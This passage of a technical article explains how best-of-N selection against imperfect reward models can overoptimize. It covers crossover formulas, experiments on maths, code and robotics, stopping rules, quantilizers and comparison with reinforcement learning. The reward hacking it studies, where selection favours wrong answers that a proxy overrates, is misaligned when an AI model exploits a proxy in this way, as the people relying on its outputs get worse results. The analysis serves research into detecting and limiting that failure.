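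*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same situation as a competition between two maximum scores. If a share p of the reference model's answers is correct, N draws contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima in large samples, describes how the top correct and top incorrect scores each grow with N.

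Whether success initially rises or falls depends on how often a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two draws, selection matters only if one answer is correct and the other is not, so success rises from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when the correct answer scores higher more than half the time. Combining this initial direction with the direction at large N gives four phases. The last column applies when both groups' scores follow bell curves.

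| From N = 1 to N = 2 | As N grows without limit | Typical curve | Condition for bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement | Correct answers have the higher mean and at least as wide a spread |
| Falls | Approaches 100% | Decline, then recovery | Correct answers have the lower mean but the wider spread |
| Rises | Approaches 0% | Improvement, then decline | Correct answers have the higher mean but the narrower spread |
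| Falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline | Correct answers have the lower mean and no wider a spread |

The third row describes overoptimization. The difference between the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers determines the result at small N, while the difference in their spreads determines it at large N. Ordinary measures of a reward model depend mostly on the difference in means. In the maths and coding data that Yano and colleagues scored, correct answers had the higher mean, but incorrect answers often had the wider spread.

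They also estimate where the incorrect answers take over. The highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). Using subscripts c and w for correct and wrong answers, and ignoring the difference between N and the number of answers in each group, the two maxima are equal when

μc + σc √(2 log N) = μw + σw √(2 log N)

Solving for N gives the crossover

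n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1, the predicted crossover n* is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2, because halving that difference quadruples the exponent. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

The crossover, which Yano and colleagues describe as a leading-order scale, differs from the best N, and a direct calculation shows how large the gap can be. In the table, half of the reference model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and the standard deviation in the column heading.

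| N | Success rate, incorrect spread 1.0 | Incorrect spread 1.2 | Incorrect spread 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 80% | 73% | 67% |
| 23 | 88% | 77% | 65% |
| 100 | 94% | 78% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 77% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 72% | 18% |

With a spread of 1.4, success peaks at around seven draws and has already fallen by the crossover at 23. With a spread of 1.2, it peaks at around 100 draws, although the crossover is at 270,000. Part of the gap between peak and crossover arises because √(2 log N) overstates the typical maximum at realistic values of N. Success also starts to fall as soon as the correct answers' lead shrinks relative to the random variation in the maxima, which happens well before the two maxima are equal.

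The quality-by-rank curve gives a better estimate here. Gui and colleagues note that a feature at percentile u has the most influence on the next draw when N is about u/(1 − u). With a spread of 1.4, the share of correct answers peaks at the 89th percentile, which gives N = 8. With a spread of 1.2, it peaks a little above the 99th percentile, which gives N of about 135. Both estimates are close to the values of N at which true quality peaks.

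The three proxies in the table would score similarly on an ordinary test. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they pick the correct one 76%, 74% and 72% of the time. But at N = 10,000, their success rates are 98%, 72% and 18%.

Even the first proxy fails 20% of the time at N = 7, whereas a perfect checker would fail less than 1% of the time. A perfect checker fails only if all N draws are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that when scores follow a bell curve and are more spread out among correct answers than wrong ones, the failure rate shrinks only as a power of N, apart from slower-changing factors. When the spreads are equal, it shrinks even more slowly.

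The analysis assumes independent draws, continuous scores, and a share of correct answers strictly between zero and one. It also treats the number of correct answers among the N draws as close to its expected value. The four phases apply to a wide range of score distributions, but the formula for n* requires scores in both groups to follow a bell curve. Even a modest departure can matter because the formula depends on scores far out in the tails. If incorrect answers had heavy-tailed scores and correct ones followed a bell curve, incorrect answers would eventually get the top score as N grows, whatever the standard deviations. If many answers reach the proxy's highest possible score, as with a test suite that awards full marks, they tie for selection, and the success rate levels off at the share of correct answers among them.

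All the limits in this section also assume that the reference model can keep producing new answers indefinitely. A real model can give only finitely many answers of a given length, so if N grew without limit on one prompt, best-of-N would always return the highest-scoring answer, or one of several tied for the top, and that answer could be of any quality. The theories therefore apply when N is large enough to reach the upper tail but too small to exhaust it.

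## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems allow a more direct test of best-of-N because a program can check whether an answer is right. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, runs code on test cases, or runs a proof checker on a formal proof. Each check takes very little compute, so researchers can measure true quality for thousands of answers to every problem without human labelers or a gold reward model that may share the proxy's mistakes.

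The checks also have flaws. A model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and faulty code can pass tests that miss the fault. Stored solutions can also be wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that a 70-billion-parameter model fell short of a perfect result on 128 school-level maths problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, because one stored answer was incorrect. But errors like these don't come from the reward model, so selection is much less likely to exploit them.

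### Finding a correct answer and choosing it

Best-of-N can fail because none of the N answers is correct, or because a correct answer is there and the proxy score ranks a wrong one above it. To separate these failures, researchers report pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5%, pass@N reaches 51% at N = 14 and 99.4% at N = 100. In practice nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw a pool of M answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible batches of N that contain at least one of them:

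pass@N ≈ 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

For a pool of ten answers with two correct, the estimate for N = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This is the WebGPT pool estimator applied to a proxy that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

Pass@N is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy of best-of-N with any proxy. Picking one of the N answers at random gives an accuracy of pass@1 whatever N is, and a proxy that favours wrong answers does worse.

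Averaged over many problems, pass@N usually rises more gradually than the formula implies, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set on 50% of attempts and the other half on 0.1% of attempts. Pass@N is 25% at N = 1, 55% at N = 100, 82% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 10,000. Almost all the improvement after the first ten draws comes from the hard problems.

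On those problems, a batch of 1,000 contains about one correct answer, which the proxy selects only if it outscores about 999 wrong ones. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width with means two standard deviations apart, the proxy ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, but it would pick a single correct answer out of 1,000 only about 12% of the time.

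### A peak at 400 draws

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case of accuracy falling at large N. The researchers commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *From Curiosity to Caution* also uses this set. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by its final answer. The researchers then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct, and used that probability as the proxy score.

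Best-of-100 with this verifier raised accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as N increased to 400 (at most 5.0 nats of selection), then began to fall. The researchers suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used N = 100 for most of their work because it gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

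The same kind of check produced the training labels and measured accuracy in the test. In the studies with human judges, a decline could partly reflect a gap between what labelers chose and what developers wanted. That explanation doesn't apply here, so the decline probably occurred because the verifier generalized imperfectly to new solutions.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They infer that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse signs of a good solution instead of following the reasoning through. A wrong solution can have the same signs, which may be how it gets a high score.

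### The gap between finding and choosing

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on school-level maths, harder competition maths (the MATH collection), formal proofs and competitive programming. Pass@N, which they call coverage, rose for almost every model they tried. It rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming problems for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and from 0.27% to 57% on MATH for Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. Lucky guesses probably account for a good part of the Pythia result, since many MATH answers are short numbers and the check covers only the final answer.

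For many models and tasks the curve roughly follows

log(pass@N) ≈ a × N^b

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in N then shrinks log(pass@N) by the same factor. The fit is looser than for the scaling laws of model training, and it is poor for some models on formal proofs.

When users have the same checker as the researchers, a program can use it to select a correct answer whenever at least one of the N samples is correct, so its success rate equals pass@N. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of 300 real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug, when the project's own tests were used to select the fix. Programmers may not have tests that good for a new bug.

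The results were very different for maths problems without such a checker. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 MATH problems, and the researchers compared pass@N with the best result from majority voting or reward models.

| N | Pass@N | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The extra draws produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the number of correct answers selected rose by the equivalent of about one. Accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 draws without falling. With only 128 problems, a difference of one problem is too small to distinguish a slow rise from a plateau or a slight decline.

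### Ten thousand answers and six reward models

Yano and colleagues used six newer reward models, all highly ranked on a standard test, to score the answers that Brown and colleagues had released. The data contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that tried to solve it. To estimate accuracy at a given N, they drew N answers from a pool 1,000 times and averaged the results.

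Their theory, covered in the previous section, predicts that success eventually falls when wrong answers have a lower mean score but a wider spread than correct ones. They report means and spreads for each reward model on three sets of answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, its answers to MATH, and Pythia-12B's answers to MATH. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. Both exceptions involve the same 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

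A wide spread of scores is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because best-of-N only uses the highest scores. In all six GSM8K combinations, the scores of wrong answers have a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Very bad answers with very low scores widen the spread but are never selected. The scores of correct answers are skewed in much the same way for most of the reward models, so the skew doesn't cancel out in any simple way. Bell curves also often failed a formal test of fit on the Pythia answers. For the RAMO reward model, they fitted the scores of wrong answers on only about 5% of problems.

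Sorting individual cases by mean and spread, and filling in two of the figures by subtraction, gives these shares:

| Correct answers compared with wrong ones | Predicted curve | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, at least as wide a spread | Steady improvement | 18% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Improvement, then decline | 71% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Decline, then recovery | 1% |
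| Lower mean, no wider a spread | Steady decline | 10% |

The 71% is the share of cases that meet the condition for an eventual decline, whether or not accuracy fell within 10,000 draws.

Measured accuracy looks much less alarming. The next table gives results for four of the reward models, averaged over the whole dataset and then over the cases Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 256 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
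|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| AllenAI 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy over all cases rose with every doubling of N up to 8,192 for all four reward models, though by less than one percentage point per doubling on average. The gains on some problems outweighed the losses on others.

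The fall in the hacking group has to be read with care, because a group made up of cases that go wrong will show a decline when averaged. The right-hand end of the curve also depends on very few answers. At N = 8,192, a batch drawn from a pool of 10,000 includes the pool's top-scoring answer at least 56% of the time, and 82% of the time if answers can't be drawn twice. If that answer is wrong, the case will look like a late collapse, though a second pool of 10,000 for the same problem might have a different top answer.

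### Stopping before the decline

Yano and colleagues also turned the theory into a rule for stopping early that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 draws, a program fits a mixture of two bell curves to the proxy scores so far, treating the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the curve for wrong answers is wider, the program calculates the crossover n* from the previous section, stops once it has made that many draws, and returns the highest-scoring answer so far.

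With a planned N of 8,192, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the draws for the four reward models in the table. Accuracy over all cases rose by 0.7 percentage points for the AllenAI model and changed by no more than 0.1 points for the others, although at some smaller planned values of N the rule lowered it by up to 0.4 points. In the hacking cases, the rule raised accuracy at N = 8,192 for every reward model, including from 3.7% to 7.9% for the smallest Skywork model and from 5.7% to 11.6% for AllenAI's.

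The rule avoided only 29% to 44% of the loss between N = 32 and N = 8,192 in those cases. One reason may be that the crossover can come long after the best N, as the previous section showed, so a program following this rule may keep drawing samples well past that point. The labels on the two curves can also be wrong. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the first few dozen scores probably all come from wrong answers, in which case the higher curve can't represent correct ones.

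At the same average number of draws, the rule was more accurate than five variants of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi when the budget was large. At an average of 1,024 draws, its accuracy was 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best variant. At 32 and 64 draws, the earlier method was ahead by at most 0.2 percentage points. So far, the rule's main practical benefit is that it reduces computation, though it also gives some protection on problems where selection goes wrong.

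### Pools of 256 answers

Gui and colleagues tested whether average accuracy measurably falls as N increases within the range that a pool of answers covers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer both with and without the question, which gives 16 combinations of dataset, reward model and format. The researchers counted a decline only if the drop in accuracy from the peak to N = 256 was too large to be sampling error, after allowing for having picked the peak from the same data.

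With the question included, none of the eight curves showed such a decline. Seven peaked before N = 256, but their later losses were between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Brown and colleagues found the same kind of plateau.

Accuracy did decline in one combination without the question. When Tulu-3 8B, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256. Hiding the question seems an obvious cause, since an answer is hard to judge without it. The researchers tested this by replacing the question with a fixed placeholder, and then by pairing each answer with a question from a different problem.

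| What Tulu received | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss from best N to 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The clear decline disappeared with the placeholder, even though the placeholder gives no information about the problem, so the important difference seems to be the format. In the answer-alone condition, the answer took the place of the user's message, whereas in the other three it followed a user's message as the assistant's reply. A reward model trained on ordinary conversations would have had few training examples of the first arrangement. An apparently minor error in how a developer formats the input could therefore turn a proxy that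 is safe at N = 256 into one that does harm after a few draws.

True quality starts to fall at about the 75th percentile of the proxy score, not just among the rare answers at the very top, which is why so few draws are enough to reveal the decline. Among the top 1% of answers, correctness was 3.1 points below the average for unselected answers. These top answers tended to be shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer, so a simple preference for longer answers does not explain the failure.

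### Public pools and code

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. Four models from different developers generated the answers: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The prompts cover five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming (the MBPP+ set) and following precise instructions. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each task, for a total of 65 combinations.

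In 59 of the 65 cases, answers with proxy scores in the top eighth were correct at least as often as unselected answers. The exceptions were six of the 13 reward models tested on programming.

| Reward model, on Python problems | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss from best N to 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
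| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |

In theory, a second draw improves results when the proxy ranks more than half of such pairs correctly, and the table fits this condition. The four reward models below 50% did best with no selection (N = 1), and the two above 50% peaked at N = 2. Only Eurus met the researchers' strict definition of a rise followed by a decline. The four models that peaked at N = 1 ranked code poorly from the start, which is a simpler fault than overoptimization. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size didn't prevent this fault.

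High-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of it, but less likely to include examples or tests. These correlations don't establish which features raised the scores.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the answers. The top eighth of Llama 3 8B's programs by Eurus's scores were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, while the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 13 points less often. Selecting with the other five reward models also helped with some language models and hurt with others. An N that is safe for a reward model with one language model may therefore be unsafe with another.

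### Choosing a cap on N from labelled data

A developer with a set of labelled answers can check for a decline before choosing N. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each combination in half. If the top eighth of answers in one half were correct less often than average, they capped N at the value from 1 to 32 that worked best in that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves.

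Across all 65 combinations, accuracy was on average 0.9 percentage points higher than with best-of-32. Almost all of this gain came from the six bad programming combinations, which improved by an average of 9.2 points. Four of those six gains remained significant after a correction for testing many combinations. For most of the six, the useful cap was N = 1, which means no selection, so the test was mainly useful for detecting reward models that should not be used to select code at all.

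The researchers then compared ways of predicting where a cap would help. Given one half-dataset where a cap clearly helped and one where it did not, their measure of the top eighth rated the first as riskier 98% of the time. The ordinary share of correctly ranked pairs did so 97% of the time, too small a difference to be reliable. The examples in the previous section show that a reward model can rank pairs well and still fail at large N, but in these data the reward models that failed also ranked pairs badly. This should be expected with at most 32 draws, because a fault confined to the top 1% of answers would hardly show. The spread of the scores alone was useless for prediction, because it doesn't show whether the high scores belong to correct answers.

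### How common decline is

One paper finds that 71% of cases meet the condition for an eventual decline, while the other describes failures as rare. Comparing the two papers' measurements resolves most of this disagreement.

| | 10,000-answer pools | 256-answer pools | 32-answer pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest N reported | 8,192 | 256 | 32 |
| Selection at that N, at most | 8.0 nats | 4.5 nats | 2.5 nats |
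| Writers of the answers | Open models, including very weak ones | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Four models from 2024 |
| Reward models | Six recent, highly ranked | Four recent | Thirteen older |
| What the count refers to | Wrong answers to one problem have a lower mean score and wider spread | Average accuracy measurably falls | Top eighth of answers is worse than average |
| How often | 71% of cases | 1 of 16 | 6 of 65 |

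The 71% refers to what would happen on single problems if N grew without limit and scores followed bell curves. With the reported means and spreads for the smallest Skywork model, the formula puts the crossover at a few hundred draws for Llama's GSM8K answers and at more than 10^20 for Pythia's MATH answers, where the two spreads are almost equal. Both count as meeting the condition, even though 10^20 draws is infeasible. These calculations use overall averages, and individual problems will vary widely around them.

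Averaging also hides declines. Gui and colleagues averaged accuracy over hundreds of prompts. When accuracy in the larger pools is averaged the same way, it also improves steadily up to N = 8,192, which agrees with their measurements.

Pool size explains much of what remains. In the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, average accuracy was slightly higher at N = 256 than at N = 32 for three of the four reward models in their table, and only one point lower for the fourth. Accuracy fell steeply only after 1,000 draws. A researcher using pools of 256 answers would have seen almost no decline, even though these cases were chosen because selection goes wrong in them.

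The effect of the generating model's strength is harder to determine. A weak model produces more wrong answers for each correct one, which gives wrong answers more chances to get the top score. But the wider spread of wrong answers was most pronounced for Llama on the easy GSM8K problems and barely visible for Pythia on MATH. Those two cases differ in both model and problem difficulty, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

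Newer reward models do not fully solve the problem. The failures in the 32-answer pools all involve older models scoring code, but results also decline at large N in some cases with the recent models that scored the 10,000-answer pools. Settling the question would require an experiment that uses the same problems, writers and reward models at every N, reports results for individual problems, and confirms any declines at large N on a second pool.

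Even then, a decline would still be possible beyond the largest N tested, so someone who draws 16 answers per question can rely on these results more than someone who draws 100,000.

### A test outside text

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, applied best-of-N to a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. A simulated robot carried out the best one, and the process repeated. The researchers added errors to the predictions, such as misplacing objects by about ten centimetres, and compared the choices with those of an error-free simulator. Over 60 test cases, increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from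 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty predictions and to 49.8% with perfect ones, so errors again reduced the gain without reversing it. Some groups of tasks got worse. In one, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and further runs showed a similar fall. But the researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, and in this group the proxy score fell as well, so it isn't a clear case of overoptimization. A check on individual decisions under the misplaced-object error gives stronger evidence. When the program could choose only among movements that it predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

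## What a given amount of selection can produce, compared with reinforcement learning

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the reference model has written, so selection can make any kind of answer only so probable, even when the proxy score is badly wrong. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because it changes the model that writes the answers.

### The factor-N bound

Take any set of answers, such as all answers that contain a working computer virus, and let p be the probability that a single draw falls in the set. Best-of-N can return a member of the set only if at least one of the N draws is a member. The chance of that can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual draws, so

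P(best-of-N returns a member of the set) ≤ N × p

Best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of any answer, or any set of answers, by at most N. With N = 1,000, an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected.

For a single answer, the bound also follows from the exact formula that Beirami and colleagues prove for its probability after selection, F^N − F⁻^N. This expression factors into

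(F − F⁻) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) F⁻ + … + F⁻^(N−1))

The first factor is the answer's original probability, and the second is a sum of N terms, none of them above 1.

The proof doesn't rely on any property of the proxy score, so the bound holds for a perfect judge, a faulty reward model, or an attacker who ranks the most harmful answers first. The bound also limits averages, so if no answer has negative harm, best-of-N raises the average harm by at most a factor of N.

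The bound applies to one prompt at a time, and p can be much higher on some prompts than on others. The expected number of these answers also grows with the number of prompts. If p is one in a million on every prompt, a service that answers a million prompts with best-of-1,000 could return about 1,000 of them, compared with about one from single draws.

A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Best-of-1,000 produces a divergence of at most 5.91 nats, but another distribution with the same divergence could give the one-in-a-million event a probability of about 48% by putting nearly all of its divergence into that event.

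### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method with the same kind of bound while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She was concerned about software that maximizes a goal that leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, published in 2016, ranks the possible actions by the proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, using the probabilities of an ordinary base distribution.

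A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10% of the distribution. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before, which is the factor-N bound when q = 1/N. For language models, a quantilizer gives the same distribution as rewind-and-repeat, the threshold filter from the second section.

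| | Best-of-64 | Quantilizer with q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in probability | 64 times | 64 times |
| Increase for an answer just above the top 1/64 cutoff | 24 times | 64 times |
| KL divergence | 3.17 nats | 4.16 nats |
| Average gain in proxy score, if scores follow a bell curve | 2.34 standard deviations | 2.51 standard deviations |

Best-of-64 favours the very highest scores within the top 1/64, whereas the quantilizer treats everything above the cutoff alike.

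The cap on probabilities gives a guarantee about true quality if the proxy never underrates an answer. Suppose it overrates the reference model's answers by k points on average. A quantilizer can raise this average error to at most k/q, so

average true quality ≥ average proxy score − k/q

The same argument works for best-of-N with Nk in place of k/q. In the bell-curve example, if k is 0.01 standard deviations, the possible loss is 0.64. That leaves a guaranteed gain over the average proxy score of an unselected answer of 1.87 for the quantilizer and 1.70 for best-of-64. If k is 0.04, the possible loss is 2.56, and neither method guarantees any gain.

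Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap has a better guarantee of this kind. In the worst case, all the overrating is on the answer whose probability has risen most. Every method with the same cap therefore has the same worst-case loss, and the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score among them.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that when the proxy can both underrate and overrate answers without limit, only the unchanged base distribution keeps a guarantee. For example, if a proxy overrates half of all answers by 1,000 points and underrates the other half by 1,000, its average error is zero, but a method that selects only from the overrated half loses 1,000 points.

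He also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot received a proxy score for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving forward. In all three tasks, quantilizers had higher true scores than reinforcement learning on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players on the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

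### Selection repeated within one answer

The factor-N bound assumes a single choice among finished answers. A program can also draw N versions of the first paragraph, keep the highest-scoring one, draw N continuations of it, and so on. Beirami and colleagues call this blockwise best-of-N and prove that its KL divergence is at most

(average number of blocks in a selected answer) × (log N − (N − 1)/N)

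The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is a sum with one term per block. The bound for a single choice applies to each block, given the text so far.

Choosing the best of 16 blocks at each of ten steps allows up to 1.84 nats per step, or 18.4 nats in total. This requires drawing 160 blocks, about as much text as 16 whole answers. Choosing once among whole answers would require about 250 million of them to reach 18.4 nats.

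The cap on how much selection can multiply an output's probability also compounds from step to step, reaching 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion, after ten steps of best-of-16. Suppose a harmful answer requires ten consecutive steps of a particular kind, and the reference model takes such a step a quarter of the time. A single draw produces the whole sequence about once in a million attempts. If the score favours these steps, best-of-16 selects one 99% of the time at each step, so the full sequence appears in 90% of answers. Best-of-160 on whole answers would produce it at most 0.015% of the time.

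Stepwise selection has this effect when an answer is rare because it combines many fairly common steps. The effect is much smaller when an answer depends on one extremely rare step, because only the 16 draws at that step can produce it.

Selection can raise the proxy score as much as reinforcement learning can. Suppose the score of a whole answer is the sum of ten independent step scores, all drawn from the same normal distribution. Choosing the best of 16 candidates at every step then raises the whole-answer score by 5.6 standard deviations on average. Choosing the best of 16 whole answers generates the same amount of text but raises the score by only 1.8.

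These figures depend on several conditions:

- At each step, the N draws must be independent samples from the reference model, given the text so far.
- The scoring model must be able to rate unfinished answers. If it prefers openings that lead to poor endings, the nats go to waste.
- The total of 18.4 nats is an upper bound. A block with only two equally likely continuations can contribute at most 0.69 nats, whatever N is.
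- The number of blocks is an average over the selected answers. If the score favours long answers, that number can rise.

Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller.

Developers can also repeat selection by training the model on the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-N answers to train Llama 2 further. If training copied the selected distribution perfectly, a second round of best-of-16 would choose among 16 answers that were each already the best of 16, which amounts to best-of-256. Ten rounds using the same scoring method would amount to best-of-16^10, or up to 26.7 nats. This is already close to reinforcement learning, because the model changes between rounds.

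### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares the two methods directly. Gao and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxies that they had used for best-of-N, and scored the results with the same gold reward model. Except in one set of runs, they used no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gold score again rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted it:

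R = d(α − β log d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β have their own values for reinforcement learning. The score peaks at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

where its height is β times d. It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-N the corresponding figure was four. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers found that the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They could use the same α for every proxy size, so only β changed as the proxies grew.

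Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. For example, with invented coefficients α = 0.413 and β = 0.125, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.25 after 100 nats. The invented best-of-N curve in the section on gold reward models reached the same height after 6.25 nats. At that point, the reinforcement learning curve has reached 0.75.

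The difference arises partly because best-of-N always draws from the same model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced. Doubling N therefore adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

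The methods look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-N, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not exploit the proxy's errors much faster than best-of-N did.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

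### How far reinforcement learning can go before quality falls

In 2022, OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, equivalent to best-of-60,000, before true quality began to fall. OpenAI hoped to go much further with better reward models and training methods.

Newer work suggests that no single figure applies to all models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied answers instead of penalizing distance from the reference model, using Pythia, a family of open language models. In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL divergence grew roughly linearly during training without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimized at a similar KL divergence, even with very tight limits on the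 size of each training update. Because the middle-sized model did worst, size alone doesn't explain the result.

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit under which the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. The limit applies to any method that stays within a given KL divergence, including reinforcement learning. Their measurements followed the predicted trend for both exponential tilting and best-of-N. A cap in nats that was right for a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons would therefore probably be too strict for one trained on a million.

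### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization

In theory, reinforcement learning should need slightly less KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, because its ideal result with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution from the second section. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution and has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of this optimum. The much larger KL divergence of reinforcement learning in the experiments must therefore come from how training works in practice and from the lack of a KL penalty in most of the runs.

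One likely reason is that training makes some changes that, as Gao and colleagues point out, raise the KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. For example, a model might make 20 independent style choices in each answer, such as between two spellings, and originally pick each option half the time. If training makes it always pick the same options, the KL divergence is 20 × 0.69, or 13.9 nats. That is more than the KL divergence of best-of-1,000,000, and the answers may be no better or worse.

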